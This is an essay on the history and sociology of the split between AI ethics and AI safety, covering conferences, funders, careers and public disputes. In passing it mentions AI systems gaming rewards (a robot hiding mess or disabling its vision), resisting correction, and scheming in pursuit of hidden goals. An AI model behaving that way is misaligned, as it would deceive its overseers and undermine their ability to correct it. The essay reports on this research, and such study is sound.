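# Why AI Ethics and AI Safety Became Separate Fields, and What They Share

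## The two communities and the sociology used to study them

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI ethics works mainly on harms caused by systems already in use, such as treating some groups of people worse than others, and on holding the companies behind those systems accountable. AI safety works mainly on keeping very capable AI systems under human control and on preventing catastrophe. The risk of the most severe catastrophes, human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is called existential risk.

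A typical question in AI ethics is whether a bank's loan-approval model rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another and, if so, who has to fix it. A typical question in AI safety is how a developer can find out whether a model that follows its instructions in every test will still follow them once the tests stop.

Both fields have older roots, including in technology ethics and safety engineering, but they took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began putting AI systems to practical use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of expert opinion in both fields, traces AI safety to early work on system safety and on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals or values people intend, though it is disputed which people those should be. AI ethics formed around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and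 accountability, and gave a central place to the people affected by the technology. Its two main conferences are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared papers from the two fields and found that they differ in approach as well as topic, in that AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

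Many people who work on the harms of AI belong to both communities, or to neither. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, describe the two as overlapping and call the opposition between them a false binary. Their longer essay, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), rejects two caricatures. In one, an AI ethics researcher thinks the problems are social and the excitement about AI is hype. In the other, an AI safety researcher thinks the problems are technical, believes the excitement, and belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Real people mix these views. Someone can believe that uncontrollable AI might cause human extinction and also that AI companies profit from talk of extinction. The two fields also agree on a fair amount, for instance that technology companies usually do not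 take ethics and responsibility seriously enough. The number of camps is itself unsettled. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some writers treat alignment as a third camp, while others place it under AI ethics or AI safety.

Bristow and his co-authors think the fields have a real disagreement, mainly over how likely AI systems are to act on their own and escape control. AI safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to quarrels about urgency, money and regulation, and to suspicion that the other side is arguing in bad faith. Tactless behavior makes the conflict worse. The essay reports anecdotes of AI safety people going to AI ethics conferences and bluntly asking attendees why they dismissed the risk of rogue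 systems, which the attendees experienced as interrogation.

The essay relies on argument and anecdote, and it withholds some of its references to protect individuals, so it cannot establish how many people belong to both communities. The published research looks more divided than the essay might suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers they studied as disengaged from the other field.

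People often call the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term", which is convenient but not very accurate. Bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, as *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out, and failures of control could do serious damage within a decade, if they haven't already. The labels also hint that people concerned with "near-term" problems are short-sighted and that those concerned with "long-term" problems have foresight. "Ethics" and "safety" are imperfect labels too, since a system that discriminates is hardly safe for the people it harms, but they don't imply when the harms will occur.

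Sociologists and historians of science have studied conflict and cooperation between neighbouring fields for decades. Two of their concepts apply directly to AI ethics and AI safety. Boundary-work is how groups set themselves apart from others, and a trading zone is where groups work together despite such divisions.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for the property that separates science from everything else, but no candidate held up well. People still draw the line every day when journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific and funders pay physicists but not psychics. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, proposed to study how they do it. He defined boundary-work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science (to its methods, values or practitioners, for example) in order to build a social boundary that excludes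 some other activity. They do this in public, often before people who control money or authority.

Gieryn's fullest example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the Victorian period, when British scientists had few jobs and poor facilities. The clergy and the engineers and mechanics stood in the way of improving these conditions. The clergy had power over education and over how the public understood nature, and the authorities called for public prayer during a cattle plague in 1865 and a cholera epidemic in 1866. Engineers and mechanics had the steam engine and the telegraph to their credit, and many Britons thought they had produced these without any help from science.

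Tyndall described science differently depending on which group he was arguing against. Against the clergy, he presented science as useful and empirical because it checked theories against observed facts. Against the mechanics, he presented it as a theoretical search for the unseen causes behind the facts, worth having as culture even if it made no money. He told a Glasgow audience in 1876 that brewers had learned from long experience "the conditions, not the reasons, of success".

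Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Science really is both empirical and theoretical, both useful and pure, so its spokesmen can choose among several defensible descriptions, and their interests guide the choice. Likewise, in the AI dispute, showing that a description of a rival field serves the speaker's interests does not show that the description is false. It is less clear whether Tyndall's rhetoric worked. Public money for civil science reached about £2 million by 1914, but Gieryn claims only that the ideology "seems" to have helped, and he cannot separate its effect from that of everything else that changed in those decades.

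He names three occasions on which boundary-work is likely:

- **Expanding authority.** A profession wants ground that another profession claims, as Tyndall did, and heightens the contrast in its own favour.
- **Excluding rivals from within.** A group wants to keep authority and resources to itself, and labels competitors "pseudo" or "amateur". Edinburgh's anatomists did this in the early nineteenth century to the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. The phrenologist George Combe failed to get a university chair or a section in the British Association, though physiologists went on to absorb some of phrenology's ideas.
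- **Protecting autonomy.** A profession facing outside control puts the blame for bad consequences on somebody else. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that open scientific communication had played a very small part in the flow of military technology to the Soviet Union, and that the government should leave university research unrestricted.

AI ethics and AI safety are both research fields, so their dispute is not one between science and non-science. Gieryn expected boundary work to occur within science too. In his conclusion he writes that the same rhetorical style is "no doubt useful" for marking off disciplines, specialties and theoretical orientations inside science. He does little to test this, though his phrenology case comes close, since both sides claimed to be scientists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh already apply the term "boundary work" to arguments over who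 does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. Later scholars have also broadened the concept. *Boundary Work among Groups, Occupations and Organizations* (2019), a literature review, describes three kinds of boundary work. In the competitive kind, which includes all of Gieryn's cases, people seek an advantage over others; in the collaborative kind, they align boundaries so that they can work together; and in the configurational kind, they rearrange which groups stand apart and which combine.

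### Trading zones

The historian of physics Peter Galison had the opposite puzzle of why cooperation happens at all. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists with different theories can mean different things by the same word, such as "mass", and so partly talk past each other. Galison observed in *Trading Zone* that physics is full of such gaps but works anyway. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have their own journals and meetings, and they often disagree about what exists and how to prove it.

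He took his answer from anthropology. In the southern Cauca Valley of Colombia, some peasants secretly had a banknote baptised in place of a child, believing it would later return to its owner and bring more money with it. A landowner who took such a note over a shop counter saw ordinary money, but the sale still went through. A trading zone is a setting like this, where groups achieve "a local coordination despite vast global differences".

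Galison's main scientific case is the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar from late 1940 and put electrical engineers at desks next to physicists. The engineers' usual circuit theory failed for microwaves, because the waves were about as long as the components were wide and the energy radiated away. The physicists could describe what was happening with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but nobody could solve those afresh for every piece of hardware. A group around the theorist Julian Schwinger adapted an old engineering device, the "equivalent circuit". It replaces a complicated hollow pipe, on paper, with an imaginary circuit of ordinary components that imitates its relevant behaviour and can be solved with routine algebra. This gave the engineers calculations they could use, while the two groups remained distinct. After the war, Schwinger took the same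 approach to the quantum theory of electrons and light, setting aside details that an experiment cannot reach.

This was a favourable case for trade because the groups were building a device that everyone wanted for the war effort. Galison says they coordinated in ways that had seemed impossible in peacetime. AI ethics and AI safety have no single machine to build together, so if they trade, it will probably be over narrower tasks.

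Equivalent circuits gave the two groups the beginnings of a contact language, a term Galison borrows from linguistics. A contact language may be a jargon of a few terms or a pidgin, a simplified language that people use for trade and nobody speaks from birth. A pidgin becomes a creole when it is rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. Such exchanges can be unequal. In what is now Papua New Guinea, traders used a simplified form of Motu to swap pots and sea products for game, and colonial police later adopted it, expanded it and spread it by force.

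Groups can also coordinate around a shared object. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the history of a zoology museum at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939, where professional scientists depended on amateur collectors, a wealthy patron, university administrators and hired hands. These people wanted different things from the work. Strict common rules for collecting specimens helped hold it together, as did a set of boundary objects, including animal species and the terrain of California. A boundary object is loose enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise. It can be abstract or concrete, and Star and Griesemer's four types include repositories and standardised forms. They conclude more generally that people do not need consensus to cooperate.

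Interactional expertise is the ability to converse competently in a specialty without being able to practise it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the term to Harry Collins's fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists, during which Collins, a sociologist, found himself arguing with them about technical matters. He later took a test in which a physicist put questions online to him and to a real gravitational-wave physicist. Collins was identified as the physicist slightly more often than the real one was, according to Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*.

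The same chapter gives an example closer to the AI case. Shannon Conley, a political scientist and one of its authors, spent three months in a genetics laboratory in Vancouver, where the staff feared she had come to look for damaging information and lecture them on ethics. She learned their language and a routine method of copying DNA, and by the end she was leading a laboratory meeting on responsible innovation. This is one person's experience, and partly her own account of it, but it shows suspicion giving way to exchange without either side changing profession.

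Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, restate a scheme that sorts trading zones by whether people cooperate freely or under coercion, and by whether their cultures merge or stay distinct. When people cooperate freely, they form an inter-language zone if their cultures merge, as in biochemistry, or a fractionated zone if their cultures stay distinct and share only a boundary object or interactional expertise. A coerced zone is enforced if the cultures stay distinct and subversive if they merge, which *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* describes as one group's language overwhelming the other's. In a fractionated zone, not everyone has to learn the other group's language, because a few ambassadors can spend time with that group and represent its thinking to their own.

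Collins and Evans complain that scholars often use "trading zone" and "boundary object" as if the terms explained how people cooperate. The complaint is fair, and the same standard should apply when the terms are used for AI ethics and AI safety. A workshop with speakers from both fields should be called a trading zone only if one can show what each side gave and what it received.

### What the two ideas predict

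If Gieryn is right, researchers in AI ethics and AI safety should describe each other's field most harshly when funding, public attention or influence over regulation is at stake, and more mildly when little is. They should also draw different contrasts for different audiences, as Tyndall did. If the contrasts were equally sharp whatever was at stake, that would be evidence against Gieryn and would suggest that the fields simply disagree.

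On Galison's account, we should expect people to cooperate on particular tasks while still disagreeing about what the tasks are ultimately for. An AI ethics researcher and an AI safety researcher might build the same test of a model, one to document discrimination and the other to catch deception, without ever agreeing on which matters more. It would be evidence against this account if joint work broke down as soon as its ultimate purpose came up, or only ever involved people who had agreed on that purpose beforehand. Separate conferences and identities would not be, since Galison's physicists kept theirs.

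Both predictions can be true at once, because the same researchers may emphasize the differences between the two communities in an open letter and exchange methods with the other community in a technical project.

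## How separate conferences, funders and careers were built

Two meetings held three weeks apart shaped much of what the fields are today. A workshop on fairness in machine learning met in Montreal on 12 December 2014, and a conference on the future of AI opened in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2 January 2015. Different donors funded the work that followed, and by 2018 each field had its own institutions. But for part of that time, the two fields could plausibly have grown together.

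### AI ethics: a workshop, two conferences and an institute

Researchers had worked on values and bias in computing long before 2014. *Studying People to Study AI* traces the roots of both fields to science and technology studies, which looks at how technologies and societies shape each other. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified the ways bias gets into computer systems. In 2012, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a mathematical definition of fairness that requires an algorithm to treat similar people similarly.

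The subject still had no meeting of its own inside machine learning. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas announced one in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major conference in the field. They were responding to a review of "big data" that President Obama had ordered that year, which warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. NeurIPS still lists the workshop's questions. They cover how a model can stay accurate once its designers remove discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, whether a model stays accurate if the public can see what it relies on, and whether anyone can test an existing system for compliance with a policy.

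The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended and was delighted that the workshop happened at all. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), she recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else who was thinking about them. People like her apparently hadn't come across the earlier literature.

The workshop's successor first met, under the name FAT*, on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. Its organisers expected more than 450 people. A committee of 46 researchers from many disciplines chose 17 papers for the programme. One of the two prize-winning papers calculated how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer. The other examined a tool that helped staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The conference joined the Association for Computing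 Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and took its present name, ACM FAccT, after the 2020 meeting.

AIES had held its first meeting in New Orleans three weeks earlier. The meeting sold out with over 300 people, according to a short retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, had meanwhile founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which opened on 15 November 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists the institute's subjects as civil rights, biased data, labour and automation, and "safety and infrastructure". The institute worked with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to understand which communities AI affected most. Its advisory board included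 Dwork and the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, so lawyers who dealt with discrimination could advise on the research from the start.

### AI safety: from the fringe to a funded field

AI safety began mostly outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the field's origins further back, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960 that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people.

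Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, influenced many of AI safety's most prominent researchers to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In 2003 Bostrom described the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal with catastrophic results. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how people might lose control of machines much more intelligent than themselves. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics considered all this "very fringe" until quite recently.

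At the San Juan conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought leading AI researchers together with experts in economics, law and ethics. According to its *AI conference* (2015), FLI kept the press out, and nobody could share what a speaker had said without permission.

An open letter followed within days. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dated 11 January, reported over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers among the signatories. The letter is hosted on Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a page that is dated October 2015, nine months after the letter's release, and now shows 11,251 signatures. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and the founders of DeepMind signed alongside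 Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, so a signature on it is weak evidence that the signatory worried about existential risk.

*January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reported that Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for a research programme. By July, FLI had picked 37 teams from almost 300 proposals, and *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) put the awards at about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, contributed $1,186,000. The winners worked on law, policy and economics as well as computer science.

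One of those grants supported Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper that gave AI safety a research programme machine-learning researchers could recognise. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They described five problems, using an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. Its designer rewarded cleaning and forgot about everything else in the room.
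- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess covers the mess up, or disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people don't have time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: the robot learns by trying things out, and some things, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, it must never try.
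- Distributional shift: habits that served the robot well in one building do damage in another.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a system the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the objective is right but impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift arise while the system learns, or because it learned from the wrong data. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could run experiments on all five straight away. They added that the discussion didn't need to include superintelligence, which could make it needlessly speculative.

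Krueger gives a less flattering account of why the language changed. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that the field adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015, in what he sees as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by grouping it with matters like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites "Concrete Problems" as an example. This is one participant's recollection, and Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason, that discussion is more precise when it focuses on practical problems. If Krueger is right, the name was broad enough that people with no interest in extinction began calling themselves AI safety researchers, and others then popularised the term "AI existential safety" to mark the difference. Both moves would count as boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, the first to gain authority and the second to keep the field's identity.

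### Whether the fields could have grown together

The research agenda behind the 2015 letter gave considerable space to law and ethics. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted it. The January version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), lists unemployment, inequality, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for self-driving cars among its short-term priorities, and covers loss of control mainly under the long-term ones. Their 2016 version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, kept the legal and ethical questions and added a few, including whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists.

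The January version of the agenda does not mention discrimination by algorithms, though it was finished six weeks after the Montreal workshop. It brings up race, class and gender only in a passage on how automation might widen income gaps. The omission seems to reflect who contributed more than it reflects hostility. The drafters thanked economists, lawyers and many AI researchers for comments, and wrote that the questions would need computer scientists, legal experts, political scientists and ethicists. AI Now, by contrast, went to civil rights organisations to learn about the people AI affected.

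"Concrete Problems" came closer to AI ethics. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness, and they listed "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?" among related problems, citing Dwork's 2012 paper and others. They expected "fruitful intersection" between such topics and their own, and one of their examples already involves both. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on accented speech and is often confident in its mistakes, so they proposed building one that knows when it is uncertain. An AI ethics researcher could use the same experiment to study which speakers the product fails. Still, the paper's research programme was about accidents, and fairness appeared only as one line in a list of related subjects.

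The first AIES is the best evidence that the fields could have shared a conference. Its call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, invited work on fairness and transparency, value alignment, "human-level AI" and "controlling AI". FLI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative were among the sponsors. The programme guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists a session on value alignment followed by one on bias and fairness in the same room, both chaired by the economist Jason Furman. An ACLU speaker gave an invited talk on civil rights that afternoon. Francesca Rossi, who had commented on the 2015 agenda and signed the letter, chaired the AI part of the programme, and Russell sat on the committee with Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology.

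Sharing a room isn't trade in Galison's sense, however, and the programme doesn't show anyone using a method from the other side. Each session ended with a 20-minute panel of its own speakers, so Ryan Carey discussed his paper on AI systems that resist correction with other alignment speakers, and the fairness researchers had their own panel an hour later. Krueger remembers the fields as almost entirely separate in these years, even though people grouped them together when discussing "short-term" and "long-term" safety.

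FAT* was narrower from the beginning. Its announcement covered the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithms, but not loss of control. AIES later came to be seen as an AI ethics conference too. It is hard to say why, but one likely reason is that AI safety researchers needed conferences less and less.

### Where people publish and what counts as evidence

AI ethics researchers usually write papers for conferences such as FAccT, where academics from several disciplines review them, and the papers count towards a university career. Many AI safety researchers publish first, or only, online. They post preprints or write for LessWrong, a forum of the "rationalist" community that grew up around Yudkowsky's ideas, and for its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

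AI safety researchers outside universities have given several reasons for not publishing in the usual places. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend much of that time on peer review. Krueger asked researchers why they didn't publish and also heard more mundane reasons: they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and nobody wanted to write them.

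The Alignment Forum also shows how a community can choose its own reviewers. To join, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, such as by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough. An AI ethics researcher who wanted to criticise alignment work there would first have to spend months writing for the people she disagreed with. To publish at FAccT, an AI safety researcher would have to write for reviewers from law and the social sciences and wait for their reviews.

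Computer scientists publish in conference proceedings, but philosophers and economists need journal articles, and some journals refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. AIES therefore let authors publish a one-page abstract and save the full paper for a journal. This helped academics from different departments, but no similar arrangement exists between forum posts and conference papers.

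The standards of evidence differ too. The 2018 FAT* prizes went to a mathematical result and a study of a child-welfare tool in actual use. Sorelle Friedler, co-chair of the programme committee, praised the second for combining statistics with social context. AI safety researchers have to deal with systems that don't exist yet. They can't collect cases of the worst outcomes, so they rely more on theory, forecasts and experiments that stand in for future failures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension between the fields comes less from disagreement about values than from what people learned in their original disciplines. If so, part of the dispute may come from the ordinary difficulty of getting people with different training to agree on what counts as proof.

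### Who pays, and how newcomers get in

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton (2024) studied how AI safety sustains itself. They think effective altruism, concern about existential risk and longtermism (roughly, giving great weight to the far future) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they looked at four sites: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. Their central claim is that these reinforce each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading them there. Forecasts of powerful AI make the research urgent, and prizes pay people to work on questions the community cares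 about.

This is a good description of how somebody can go from curiosity to a career without passing through a university department where people would have asked different questions. But Ahmed and her colleagues studied only AI safety. AI ethics also has its own conferences, prizes and student schemes, and their work can't show that AI ethics is any less self-reinforcing.

Effective-altruist donors fund much of this community. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, added a great deal of money through the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of his exchange's charity. Ahmed and colleagues credit its grants with strengthening the community and its influence on public thinking about AI. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community survived because it had other donors. The best known is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.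 It gave more than $205 million to groups working on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.

Foundations, universities and technology companies have supported AI ethics. The MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook helped pay for the first FAT* conference. The AI Now Institute became independent in mid-2022 and refuses corporate money, including from the companies it studies. It says its current funding comes from foundations and is not generally tied to specific projects. It gives no amounts, so its budget cannot be compared with Coefficient's grants.

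Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh believe funding strongly shapes the divide, but they leave open how far particular funders reward confrontation over cooperation. The evidence in this section fits a weaker claim, that donors paid for separate places to work. It doesn't show that they paid anyone to be hostile, and FLI's sponsorship of AIES is evidence that at least one AI safety funder wanted contact between the fields.

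The careers of Barocas and Christiano show how the routes diverged. Barocas organised the Montreal workshop in 2014 and was general chair of FAT* in 2018, by then an assistant professor at Cornell. Christiano signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student at Berkeley, co-wrote "Concrete Problems" with FLI support, worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. That nonprofit started the project that became METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. By late 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

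Newer entrants to AI safety often come through fellowships. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with mentors and depends on donors close to effective altruism. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. In AI ethics the nearest equivalent is usually a doctorate, with conferences also helping. The first AIES conference chose 20 students from 65 applicants, paid towards their travel, and introduced them to senior researchers and sponsors. These students would meet different mentors and hear about different jobs than MATS fellows, though both might be equally interested in how AI goes wrong.

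### What separation gained and what it cost

There is a strong case that AI safety needed its own institutions. For years most academics avoided alignment, and US federal agencies still had little interest in funding it in 2025. Training a frontier model that year took over 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which university departments cannot provide. Donors and companies could hire people at once, and nonprofits could offer them some of the freedom of a university without its slow pace. If the field had waited for computer science departments to take up alignment, it would probably have been much smaller when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

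It is harder to tell how much of the later growth these institutions caused. Applications to MATS rose in the years after ChatGPT, when AI itself was also changing people's minds. Publication counts don't settle the question either. *The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a group that tracks research on emerging technology, found about 30,000 articles on "AI safety" published between 2017 and 2022, and that the field grew 315% in that time. But its definition includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so an unknown share of that growth belongs to AI ethics.

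The separation left AI safety with less scrutiny from outsiders. The publication Transformer describes a field in which funders, researchers and company staff live near each other, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and often share friends, offices and partners. Most of them seem to act in good faith, but a mistaken idea can spread widely among people who already agree. A group of critics made this point about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared it with ape language studies from 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behavior. The critics want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

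Researchers at AI companies face a different problem. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one person's account of one company, but it describes pressure that a nonprofit or university would not have put on the same researcher.

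Conventional peer review wouldn't have fixed everything. Overworked reviewers in computer science hand papers to chatbots often enough that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has publicly condemned the practice. But outsiders do catch some problems. Researchers in natural language processing, for example, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. Some of these researchers have since taken up the subject themselves. In 2024 two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, openly described its attractions, which included "free pizza", students who need advisers and funders who need people to give grants to.

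## How public disputes drew the line between the fields

Separate conferences and donors explain why the two fields seldom met, but not why many of their members came to dislike each other. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just taken leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, said in a lecture that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the squabbling Judean rebels in a Monty Python film. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on the AI safety side, thinks the comparison exaggerates the hostility, but by less than one might hope.

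The hostility grew through a few public episodes between 2016 and 2023. Some of them fit Gieryn's three occasions for boundary-work (expanding authority, excluding rivals from within, and protecting autonomy) better than others.

### Crawford's essay and Gebru's exit from Google

On 25 June 2016 Kate Crawford, who would co-found the AI Now Institute the next year, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and called them a distraction from problems that AI was already causing. Her examples included Google's photo app, which had labelled black people as gorillas, and software for predicting reoffending, which ProPublica had found wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. She added that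 the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps a machine predator.

Money and attention were at stake, and Crawford mentioned both. Less than two weeks later, she and Meredith Whittaker held the first AI Now symposium, with the White House as co-host. This looks like Gieryn's expansion of authority, since she was seeking influence for a young field by sharpening its contrast with a better-funded one. As with Tyndall, the contrast could serve her field and still be accurate, and the discrimination she described was real. But calling worry about superintelligence a "distraction" is a claim about cause and effect. Evidence that algorithms discriminate doesn't show that this worry reduces efforts to fix them, and researchers only began to test that years later.

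The next episode concerned a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and did not involve AI safety. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in 2020 with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that training these models uses a lot of energy, and that the people who bear the environmental harm are often not the ones who benefit. They also argued that the web text used for training over-represents people who dominate the internet, and that there is too much of it for anyone to document properly. They called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models string words together according to how likely they are to follow one another. Readers supply the meaning, so they can easily mistake fluent nonsense for knowledge.

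Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In December 2020 the company said it had accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead and co-author, saying she had broken its security rules. The paper appeared at FAccT the following month.

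Gebru and her colleagues were defending their autonomy to publish criticism of their employer's products. Dean's reply used a scholarly standard to keep the paper out, which is also boundary-work, but the boundary was between a company and its in-house critics. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists among the grievances of AI ethics that people lost their jobs for raising harms, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. The dispute mattered for the later quarrel because people who had watched this happen had an obvious reason to distrust the kind of safety research that companies funded.

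### From the Wired essay to the pause letter

Gebru directed that distrust at AI safety in November 2022, in a Wired essay titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". By then she was running her own research institute, and Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange had collapsed a few weeks earlier. She argued that very rich donors had used effective altruism to steer AI research towards building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can do. She wrote that these donors called this safety while the companies they backed raced ahead and present harms were neglected.

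This had a basis in fact, as Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Bankman-Fried had been a large investor in Anthropic. The essay is also the clearest case of excluding rivals from within a field. Money, students and the word "safety", which she put in quotation marks, were all at stake. Edinburgh's anatomists used the label "pseudo" in much the same way to exclude the phrenologists.

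The argument reached a much larger public four months later, on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to Bristow and colleagues. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that Musk signed but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, and wrote in TIME that stopping AI might mean being willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

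The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in its first footnote, and the paper's authors replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as ways to mark synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, the harm came from things companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking data. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produce. They also objected to the longtermism of the letter's publisher and to talk of powerful digital minds, which they thought made software sound like a person and shifted responsibility away from its makers.

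GPT-4 was barely two weeks old, and legislators were deciding how to regulate it. Both groups were trying to expand their authority over that decision. I find it odd how much the proposals in the two documents share. The groups disagreed mostly about what the danger is and whom to blame for it. Others doubted the motives of one signatory, Musk. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a reprint of a Washington Post guide to the factions, mentions the suspicion that he wanted six months to catch up with his competitors.

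### The extinction statement and Bletchley

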